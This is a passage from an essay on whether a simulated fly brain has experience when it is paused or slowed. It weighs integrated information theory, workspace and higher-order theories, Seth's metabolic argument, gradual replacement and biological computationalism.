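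Tononi imagines a person looking at a plain blue screen. The neurons that respond to red are silent. If someone removed them, he argues, blue would no longer look fully blue, because the experience depends partly on the red neurons being able to fire and not firing. IIT therefore distinguishes inactive neurons, which are silent but able to respond, from inactivated ones, which can't. A vitrified brain and most halted simulations would fall into the second group.

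Bartlett (2022), in *Does integrated information theory make testable predictions*, examines two predictions of integrated information theory. The disabling prediction is that disabling neurons that were already silent can change a person's experience. The silent brain prediction is that a person could be conscious while no neurons were firing, as long as the neurons could still respond. Maudlin thought it absurd that idle machinery could matter in this way, and Bartlett credits Tononi with openly accepting that it does.

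To test the silent brain prediction, Bartlett imagines a volunteer whose brain can stay silent for at least ten seconds. During the silence, the experimenter plays either a click or a musical tone, and the volunteer has to press a button only for the click. Even getting all 20 trials right wouldn't show that the volunteer was conscious before the sound. Telling a click from a tone and moving a finger both require neurons to fire, so the sound must have ended the silence. Asking the volunteer afterwards doesn't help either, since a silent brain, like a vitrified one, can't form memories.

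The disabling prediction has a similar problem. While the volunteer watches a blue screen, the experimenter disables the silent red neurons at a random moment. Because those neurons were sending no signals, disabling them changes nothing in the rest of the brain that could make the volunteer press a button. Tononi seems to agree, since he has written that a person looking at colourless spinach would presumably still call it grey after a lesion to the silent neurons for colour, although "gray" could no longer mean the same to that person.

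Bartlett concludes that both predictions may be true but that neither can provide evidence for IIT. His argument is convincing for neurons that send no signals at all, and the same obstacle makes a resumed simulation's reports useless as evidence.

Tononi and Boly describe an experiment that seems to avoid this obstacle, but it doesn't isolate connections that do nothing. The experimenters repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the matching parts of the visual cortex. Afterwards, people saw two other, more distant spots as closer together, although the activity that those spots triggered was "presumably unchanged". But for people to give different answers after the training, some signals in their brains must have changed by the time they answered, and stronger connections can alter the signals that pass through them.

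Some experienced meditators describe a state of "pure presence", a vivid awareness of vast space without thoughts or objects. In an exploratory study that Tononi and Boly cite, the meditators' EEG signals weakened during this state, especially at the high frequencies that tend to accompany neural firing. This suggests that their neurons were firing less, but not that they had stopped. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* also points out that nobody can signal pure presence during it, so researchers must rely on later reports to determine when it occurred.

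Bartlett asks why a silent brain should feel serene, since in IIT silence is one of a vast number of states and could just as well feel like an itch or nausea. Tononi and Boly expect the conscious part of the human brain to consist largely of neurons connected in grids, and they argue that the causal structure of an inactive grid matches the experience of empty space. That answers Bartlett's question only if their account of spatial experience is right.

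### A grid of logic gates

In his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that IIT attributes enormous amounts of consciousness to simple circuits. One of his examples was a circuit that corrects errors in data, which IIT would count as far more conscious than any human if it were built large enough. Tononi accepted this conclusion in a 14-page reply and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough.

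An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If every gate in the grid outputs 0, every gate also receives 0, and the grid stays the same until something disturbs it. Tononi argued that the causal relations in the grid hold "whether the elements are on or off", and he later wrote that such a grid could be highly conscious while doing "nothing". The grid is a much larger version of the quiet pair, because a change in one gate would still spread to its neighbours. If a clock drives the grid and someone stops the clock, the derivation for the pair also applies to the grid, and the grid's integrated information falls to zero.

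In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson points out that Φ, Tononi's measure of integrated information, grows with the square root of the number of gates in a square grid but stays tiny in a single row of any length. Cutting a grid of a million gates in half severs about a thousand connections, while cutting a row of a million severs only one. So on Tononi's view, a row of gates has almost no consciousness, but the same number of gates arranged in a grid would be conscious.

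Aaronson's main objection is that people learn what "conscious" means partly from clear cases, such as that other people are conscious and walls are not. A theory that contradicts those cases should be rejected, just as we would replace a new kind of thermometer that showed boiling water was colder than ice. Tononi answered that science often overturns common sense and that a theory should be tested against facts about brains instead. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex about 16 billion, yet people who lose the cerebellum stay conscious. IIT can explain this because the modules of the cerebellum barely interact.

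Aaronson replies that removing the cerebellum shows only that a person's reportable experience doesn't depend on it. The cerebellum might still have a separate consciousness that it can't report. Aaronson argues that if Tononi rules that out because it is implausible, he should also rule out consciousness in the grid.

One reader of the blog questioned the comparison with heat. We can feel heat in many things, but each of us can observe consciousness only in ourselves. If people could feel heat only in electric kettles, they might well conclude that a frying pan can't be hot, because it has no plug. That is a good reason to be less certain that the grid feels nothing, and also less certain of IIT, because its proponents too start from their own experience and assume that what they find there holds for every possible experience.

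The dispute mainly affects whether a system at rest can be conscious. If Aaronson is right about the grid, IIT loses its reason for saying that it can, but this does not strengthen the case that a system whose clock has stopped is conscious.

### Why IIT gives the simulated fly no experience of its own

A laptop simulating a fly contains no physical grid or pair of copying elements that corresponds to the fly's neurons. Tononi and Koch compared a simulated brain to a simulated star in *Consciousness*, but they add that the computer running the simulation is as real as a brain. IIT therefore applies to the computer's transistors and wires. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that a computer as a whole would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran.

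In a living fly, neuron A acts on neuron B through a synapse. In an ordinary computer, the numbers for A and B sit in separate memory cells that don't act on each other directly. A processor reads A's number, calculates and stores a new number for B, and then uses the same circuits for the next two neurons. The memory cells influence one another only through a few narrow channels. Cutting the machine at those channels makes little difference relative to its size, so φ*s* for the whole machine is low, and small clusters of tightly connected transistors have higher values.

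Treating each simulated neuron as a single large element, made of its memory cells and its share of the processor's time, probably would not make the simulated fly count as conscious under IIT. The theory allows elements that consist of smaller parts and update over many small steps, but *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains that each such element must itself be integrated. Otherwise a system with the right kind of causal power could arise from components that lack it. A few memory cells that depend on a shared processor to affect one another seem unlikely to meet this requirement.

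In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to pairs of small systems built from on-off elements. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that reproduced everything the other did. The two still differed in experience by IIT's measure, whichever function the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues argue that a computer could likewise reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without reproducing human experience.

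IIT's proponents differ on how much this settles. Tononi and Boly say that the theory can already prove that present-day computers would not share our experience even if they did everything we do. Marshall and colleagues say that the functions a computer performs do not make it conscious, but leave open whether its own causal structure could. Any such experience would belong to the hardware. It would not be a fly's taste of sugar, and it could be much the same when the computer was running a spreadsheet.

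So if IIT is right, pausing the simulated fly on a conventional computer cannot interrupt or preserve an experience of sweetness, because there was none while the program was running. Critics find this hard to accept when the theory also implies that a grid of gates is conscious. One of Aaronson's readers noted that, under IIT, a real grid would be conscious but a computer's simulation of it would not. Aaronson adds that the two could behave identically and differ only in integrated information, which makes it hard to see what evidence could show that the theory is right about which one is conscious. *Integrated information theory* (2026), an assessment of the theory's strengths and weaknesses, explains that researchers use an algorithm to calculate the theory's quantities, but the theory does not treat consciousness as an algorithm. Showing that the program computes the right thing would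 therefore not persuade a supporter of IIT that the simulated fly is conscious.

### Chips wired like neurons

The answer could be different for neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and whose wiring imitates synapses. According to *The Problem with Phi*, Tononi and Koch claim that a neuromorphic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, while an equivalent emulation on an ordinary computer would not. If engineers built the fly's connectome into such a chip, it might have experience according to IIT, and how they paused it would then matter.

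An operator could stop the chip's clock. The circuits would hold their states but no longer act on one another, so like the halted pair they would have no integrated information. Or the operator could leave the chip on and withhold all input until its neurons fell silent. According to IIT, the chip could still have experiences in that state. If Bartlett is right that nothing in the theory implies those experiences would be pleasant, an operator who wanted to spare the fly from suffering would do better to stop the clock than to withhold input.

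Some neuromorphic chips have no central clock, and their circuits respond whenever a signal arrives. To halt one of these, the operator would have to block the connections or cut the power. Other neuromorphic chips save space by using one circuit to compute many neurons in turn. Those chips resemble an ordinary computer in the respect that matters to IIT, so we can't tell from the name "neuromorphic" whether a fly brain simulated on a chip could feel anything.

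### Theories that need signals to be moving

The other leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) surveys several of them and their implications for machines. The theories were designed to explain living brains, so any conclusion about a halted program has to be inferred from their requirements for consciousness.

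According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes work in the brain at once, mostly unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* considers it possible to give conventional computers mechanisms that select information for wider distribution. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who support the theory, find several parallels to the human workspace inside a large language model, though they warn that the model lacks a body and a lasting memory of events.

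A simulated fly with a workspace might therefore be conscious while it ran, even on an ordinary laptop. During a halt, nothing enters the workspace and no process receives a broadcast. Information already in the workspace stays there, but no process can use it until the program resumes, so it is available only in the sense that it could be used later. A running but quiet network would also fail the test if it had nothing to broadcast, so this theory would treat it like a halted network, whereas IIT distinguishes the two.

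According to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed mainly to explain vision, visual experience arises when later visual areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones and the two continue to interact. The first sweep of signals from the eye through these areas does not produce experience. A simulation paused during the later exchange can store every signal in transit, but no signal reaches its target during the pause. If the exchange itself makes vision conscious, the paused system has no visual experience.

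Higher-order theories have less clear implications for a paused simulation. They hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. For example, a brain might respond to red but not experience it until it also represents itself as seeing red. A saved file could contain both the numbers that encode red and the numbers that encode the representation of seeing it. If having both at once is enough, a paused simulation might be conscious.

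Many higher-order theorists would reject this, because they require a thought that is occurring at the time. A person's long-held belief that she dislikes a colour does not make her conscious of anything while she sleeps. These theorists could also argue that a number represents something only because of how the program uses it, but this is less persuasive, since the words in a closed book still refer to things. A higher-order theorist who thinks stored representations are enough could say that the paused simulation is conscious, but would then need a reason to deny that a printed copy of its state is conscious too.

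## Does indifference to time count against computational theories of mind?

Most of those theories imply that a simulated fly feels nothing while it is halted. Some critics go further and doubt that the program has the kind of process that experience requires even while it runs, because it could stop for a year between two steps and then continue as before.

### The argument from time

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the case in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026). For an algorithm, he points out, only the order of the steps matters. A microsecond or a million years could pass between two of them, and it would still be the same algorithm. Brains have no such freedom, because living cells must work continuously against decay. Experience, he adds, does not stutter from one state to another but flows. These points suggest an argument:

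1. A computation stays the same however much time passes between its steps.
2. Experience depends on continuous physical time.
3. So performing the right computation is not enough for experience.

Running an algorithm takes time, even though the algorithm itself has no duration. Seth accepts this, writing that computation exists out of time but computers do not. Computationalists say that experience comes from carrying out a computation, which a machine does at a particular time, so they can agree that experience happens in time. To refute them, a critic would have to show that a fast run of a program produces experience while a slow or interrupted run of the same program does not. Both runs would perform the same computation, so the computation couldn't be enough to produce experience.

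Some processes fail when they go too slowly. If a cook whisks egg whites and then waits a week to bake them, the soufflé fails even though the steps were in the right order, because the foam collapses at its usual rate during the wait. In a slowed simulation, by contrast, every process in the fly's nervous system slows down together.

In the two-neuron program, if A's spike took two steps to reach B instead of one, B would fire at step 4 instead of step 3, and A would stand at 9 after step 4 instead of 5. But if every step took a year, all the numbers would still match the original table. Similarly, a fly model that advances by 0.1 milliseconds per update represents a spike's 1.8-millisecond delay as 18 updates, however fast the model runs. The simulation preserves the ratios between its durations, but not their length by an outside clock.

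Relativity describes a case in which that length changes for a living brain. An astronaut who passed the Earth at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light would think and digest at about a tenth of the normal rate by our clocks, yet nobody expects her to lose consciousness. Seth could fairly reply that her neurons still take their usual time by her own watch, whereas a slowed computer runs slowly even by the clock beside it. But he would then have to explain why that clock matters to whether the simulated fly is conscious.

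### Metabolism and the flow of experience

Seth's explanation starts from metabolism. He thinks a brain's main function is to keep its body alive, which it does partly by predicting quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen. On his account, emotions and moods are perceptions of how well this regulation is going. The regulation extends to single cells, which continually rebuild their own material. None of this can stop for long, because a warm cell that stops working begins to fall apart.

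This explains why a brain can't stop and start like a program, but it may be a fact about what brains are made of rather than about experience. German and colleagues turned slices of mouse brain to glass, which stopped their metabolism for up to a week, and the neurons signalled to one another again afterwards. Seth could accept that result and say that experience needs metabolism only while the experience is occurring. But then the argument would no longer depend on the pause, because a laptop has no metabolism even while it is running the fly simulation.

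*Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that simulated metabolism is physically different from real metabolism, but replies that this difference alone does not show that consciousness needs biology. Seth concedes that he has no conclusive argument and that his position is a minority view. In its favor, he points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But until recently, living things were also the only things complicated enough to be plausible candidates for consciousness.

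Even if consciousness requires metabolism, it may also require computation. Chrisley, the philosopher who defended counterfactuals against Bishop, proposes that computation could be an indispensable part of a larger basis for consciousness that also includes a body or a metabolism. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses this proposal but expresses doubt that anyone could reach such a basis by adding components one at a time. If Chrisley is right, a running fly simulation still lacks metabolism, and a paused one also lacks a computation in progress.

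The flow of experience is weaker evidence. Nobody could notice a gap that left no trace, so experience should seem to flow whether or not there are gaps.

### A longer interval

An ordinary digital simulation runs in steps with intervals between them, and a pause lengthens one of those intervals. If any interval rules out experience, the simulated fly isn't conscious even while the simulation is running, so the pause adds nothing to the objection. Critics who object only to long intervals need to say how long an interval must be to rule out experience.

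The limit needn't be sharp. A film stops looking like movement if the projector slows down enough, though no exact speed marks the change. But the film has this limit because the viewer's eyes and brain don't slow down with the projector. The simulated fly has no such viewer inside it, because all its processes slow down together.

Something physical that fades between updates could limit how long the interval between them can be. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe theories on which consciousness is information in the brain's electromagnetic field. If a computer's field could carry experience and faded between updates, a long enough interval would end the experience. But this is a theory about fields and would need its own evidence. Engineers also design ordinary computers to suppress stray fields, so even the running fly simulation would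 probably lack a field that could carry experience.

Maudlin, an opponent of computationalism, describes the most extreme slow computer. His imaginary machine goes through one cycle every 1,000 years. For the other 999 years its parts lie widely scattered, until someone puts them together for the next step. A computationalist has to say that, given the right program, the machine would still produce a toothache. Maudlin finds this "exceedingly odd" but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection. He is just as mystified by how signals in neurons produce a toothache, so he gives no weight to the feeling that some other process couldn't. His case against computationalism rests instead on Olympia's idle machinery.

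Maudlin requires each step of a computation to be a physical change. Otherwise, someone could say that a rock computes without changing at all, by counting its sitting on a table until 12:01 as one state and its sitting there afterwards as the next. By this standard, the passage of time alone cannot advance a computation, so a paused fly simulation isn't simply running very slowly.

Salom states as a lemma that a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents in it can be arbitrarily slow. He illustrates this with a wooden machine that moves along a beach, reading and writing Xs and Os in the sand. The symbols encode an android whose finger gets caught in a door. A million of them form a picture of the android, and this picture might change once in a thousand years. Salom reasons that if the android would feel pain when simulated on a fast computer, it also feels pain when simulated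 on the beach.

The lemma is one step towards his conclusion that, if classical physics were complete, a brain could produce experience no better than someone writing out a very long number. He does not present it as support for computationalism. The lemma also depends on his earlier claim that agents who behave alike have the same level of experience, which is a large assumption. The simulation has to be closed because of this claim, since a robot that took a thousand years to pull its finger out of a real door would not behave like a person.

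### When would the slow fly taste sugar?

Suppose Maudlin's machine ran the boat.horse simulation at one update every thousand years. One second of fly time takes 10,000 updates, so it would take the machine ten million years. If each update took as long to compute as on an ordinary processor, the machine would be computing for only about four seconds of that time. There are three ways to say when one second of sweetness, measured in fly time, would occur.

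| When the fly tastes sugar | Duration by our clock |
|---|---|
| Only during the updates | About 4 seconds, in 10,000 pieces |
| Throughout the run | About 10 million years |
| At no definite time | None; it lasts one second of fly time |

The view that the fly tastes only during updates fits the idea that experience needs activity. But a single update may be too short to contain an experience. If the briefest experience takes a hundred milliseconds of fly time, it is spread over a thousand updates and a million years. During each update the fly would have a small part of an experience, and it is hard to say what that would be like. This difficulty already exists when the simulation runs at normal speed.

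We often treat events as continuing through their gaps. Two people playing chess by post are in the middle of a game while the letters travel. If experience works like this, the fly is tasting sugar while the machine lies in pieces. But suppose someone takes the machine apart as usual after update 5,000. If someone reassembles it 1,000 years later, the interval falls in the middle of the run. If thieves steal the parts after 900 years and no one ever reassembles the machine, the run ended at update 5,000. Whether the fly was tasting sugar 300 years into the interval would then depend on what happened centuries later.

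Whether a silence was a break in a chess game or the end of it can depend on what the players do next, but it is much harder to accept that the experience of a taste depends on what happens later. Salom makes this point as a theorem: in any system that works by classical physics, experiences accompany the system's activity and don't depend on what it does afterwards.

The remaining possibility is that the sweetness has an order and a length in fly time but doesn't happen at an exact time in ours. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom Maudlin quotes, suggested that a program and the mind that runs it might have separate experiences, "perhaps along different time scales". Defenders of this view have to give up Maudlin's natural starting thought that someone can have a toothache at 12:05. They could say that a toothache in a brain happens at an exact time only because brains run at a steady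 rate. But even if they knew everything about the machine, they couldn't tell an operator whether the fly was in pain at a given moment.

The answer that experience occurs only during the updates is the easiest of the three to defend. On this view, the slow fly can have the same experiences as the fast one, and the halted fly has none.

Salom also considers a version of the beach machine that writes each new state in a fresh row and leaves the old rows in place. The beach then holds a row for the android at peace and, further down, a row for the android in pain. If a written state were enough for experience, every row would contain an android frozen in its own instant. He calls this "somewhat ridiculous" and says it leads to many inconsistencies, which he does not list. A stronger objection, which also applied to backups of a halted fly, is that anyone could add experiences by copying a row.

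### Gradual replacement

The argument from time belongs to a wider dispute about whether minds depend on their material. A thought experiment by David Chalmers provides the best-known case for substrate independence. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), explains how it works:

1. A surgeon replaces one of a person's brain cells with a silicon part that gives the same output for every input. This seems unlikely to change her experience.
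2. The surgeon continues until the whole brain is silicon. Because each part responds as the old cell did, the person behaves exactly as before.
3. If she has lost consciousness by the end, her experience must have faded or vanished along the way while she went on describing it as vivid.
4. That is hard to believe, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

The philosopher Ned Block replies that this begs the question. If experience depends on living tissue, the person's experience would change during the operation, but she need not notice, because experience can change without her experiencing the change. Block's reply shows that the argument is not a proof. But a person who insists that the world is full of colour while experiencing none would be far more deeply mistaken about herself than someone who misses a small change.

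Seth argues that no silicon part could behave exactly like a neuron, so the thought experiment fails at the first replacement. Some neurons apparently fire spikes to protect themselves from damaging by-products of metabolism, so their firing depends on their chemistry. Neurons also release nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, and the philosopher Rosa Cao points out that a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

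A defender can answer that the part has to fire at the right times but needn't have any waste to clear, because it could calculate when a neuron would have fired to clear waste. The part needn't match the neuron perfectly either. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) observes that any analogue system varies from one run to the next, and that a digital copy can keep its errors smaller than this variation. A silicon part would therefore be good enough if it differed from a neuron no more than the neuron's own behaviour varies.

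Whether anyone could build such a part is an engineering question, and Seth may be right that nobody can. If he is, the thought experiment is much weaker, because we can learn little about real brains by imagining impossible ones. But it wouldn't follow that a silicon brain must lack experience.

Block doubts substrate independence for a separate reason, which Chandaria and colleagues call the "meat hypothesis". He distinguishes the role a mechanism plays from the mechanism itself, and thinks consciousness may depend on both. He cites comb jellies, gelatinous sea animals whose nervous system is almost entirely electrical at one stage of life, whereas ours also uses chemical signals between cells. Purely electrical nervous systems have not led to animals that seem likely to be conscious. This suggests that chemical signals may matter for consciousness, but comb jellies differ from flies and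 people in many other ways.

### Independence from material, speed and activity

Gradual replacement works only if the silicon parts keep up with their neighbours. A part that took a year to respond to a signal would do so long after the rest of the brain had processed it. The argument therefore gives no evidence about slow brains, let alone stopped ones. "Substrate independence" can easily suggest that consciousness would survive a change of material, a change of speed and a pause, so it helps to separate these three claims.

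| Independence from | Claim | Does it conflict with denying experience to the halted fly? |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The right process produces the same experience in tissue or silicon | No |
| Speed | The right process produces the same experience however slowly it runs | No |
| Activity | The right organisation produces experience even when no process is running | Yes |

A computer is made of the same silicon whether it is running or halted, so someone who thinks it feels anything only while running can't attribute the difference to the material. Likewise, a living fly and a vitrified one have the same cells. A person can therefore believe that minds could exist in any material and still think that every mind needs to be running.

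It may seem harder to separate speed from activity. If slowing the fly down never removes its experience, it might look arbitrary to say that stopping it does. Let *r* be the number of fly seconds that pass in one second of ours. For the boat.horse simulation on an ordinary processor, *r* is about 0.24. For the machine that makes one update every thousand years, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and for a halted simulation it is 0. If we measure experience in fly time, the amount that occurs in a period *T* of our time is

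*E* = *r* × *T*.

*E* approaches zero as *r* does, so there is no sudden loss when the program stops. As the simulation slows, the fly has the same experiences spread over more of our time. A sudden loss occurs only on the view that experience fills the intervals between updates, because every moment of our time would then contain experience at any *r* above zero, and none would when *r* is zero.

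### What a machine has to do to realise a mind

If consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, a theory must still specify which process it depends on. Kanai and Ma's account, intrinsic computational functionalism, concerns how a machine's parts affect one another as well as what the machine does.

They illustrate this with a system of two numbers, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and an input *u*:

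*x*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*)  and  *y*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) ⊕ *u*(*t*),

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. One machine stores *x* and *y* in two memory registers and overwrites them at each step. Another has a separate component for *y* at every step and uses each component once. A third only looks up the correct output in a table. All three can give the same outputs, but only in the first can someone hold one component at 1 and thereby change everything that *y* goes on to influence. If consciousness depends on such lasting components, machines with identical behaviour could differ in whether they are conscious.

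Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any machine with the same organisation as a conscious brain is conscious in the same way. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. Neither a film of a brain nor a stored connectome passes their test, but a running simulation might.

Their definitions also distinguish a halted machine from a running one, although they don't draw this conclusion themselves. They count a digital machine's clock and power supply as part of its physical state. As with the pair of copying elements, setting *y* to 1 can change *x* only if the clock is running. Two states count as the same only if they would respond alike to every such interference, so the running and halted machines are in different states even when their registers hold the same numbers. A computationalist can therefore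 deny, without appealing to biology, that the halted fly has experiences.

Kanai and Ma reply to Seth's concern about time that if consciousness depends on energy flow or temporal continuity, these are part of the organisation a machine has to reproduce, and a simulation without them fails to reproduce it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether consciousness is independent of the speed at which a simulation runs. Their mathematics covers systems that change in discrete steps, and they don't claim to have extended it to continuous time, which Seth thinks is what separates brains from computers.

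They raise the best objection to their own account themselves. A computer has organisation at several scales, from transistors to simulated neurons, and they have no rule for choosing the one that matters to consciousness. The choice also affects what counts as a gap, since a powered processor may go through millions of clock cycles between two updates of the simulated fly. When Chandaria and colleagues applied their framework to current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on their assumptions about which level is critical and how to read the evidence.

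### Computation that can't be separated from its material

In late 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who had also worked on the neural replay experiments, proposed a position between Seth's and ordinary computationalism. They call it biological computationalism. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) presents their own summary. Brains do compute, they argue, but not as digital computers do:

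- Brains mix discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and each shapes the other.
- No clean line separates the algorithm from the physical details that carry it out. Changing the details changes the computation.
- A limited energy supply shapes what a brain can represent and how it learns.

A digital simulation of a fly would imitate this kind of computation without performing it. Milinkovic and Aru think the material matters, but they don't restrict consciousness to living things. If consciousness depends on biological computation, a machine made of other materials might have it, provided that its computing was equally inseparable from its physics.

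Silicon can behave in this way. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the circuits worked only because of where their parts were relative to the power supply. Others depended on room temperature, a problem Thompson tried to overcome by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. A logical diagram of such a circuit would leave out part of what made it work.

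SelfAwarePatterns replies with an analogy to digital music. Converting continuous sound to digital form loses something, but the loss need not be greater than the distortion analogue equipment introduces anyway. Computers separate algorithm from physical detail because engineers build them in layers so that people can understand and repair them. Brains evolved without that requirement, so their lack of such layers doesn't show that layered machines can't do the same work.

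This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a digital computer could never match what a brain does. It is less effective against Milinkovic and Aru, who think the way a brain does it may matter. A computer might match what a brain does by different means, as a recording reproduces the sound of a violin without strings. Their argument is also incomplete, because they describe how brains compute and what would follow if consciousness depended on that, but don't show that it does. Brains have many features that digital computers lack, and most of them may have nothing to do with experience.

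If they are right, an operator would find it very hard to pause a conscious machine. Its activity would not be divided into updates, so the operator could not stop it between steps. A file could record many of its voltages, but another machine that loaded the file would compute something slightly different because its physics would be slightly different. The operator would have to stop the whole machine, as German and colleagues did with their slices of brain, and then restart that same machine.
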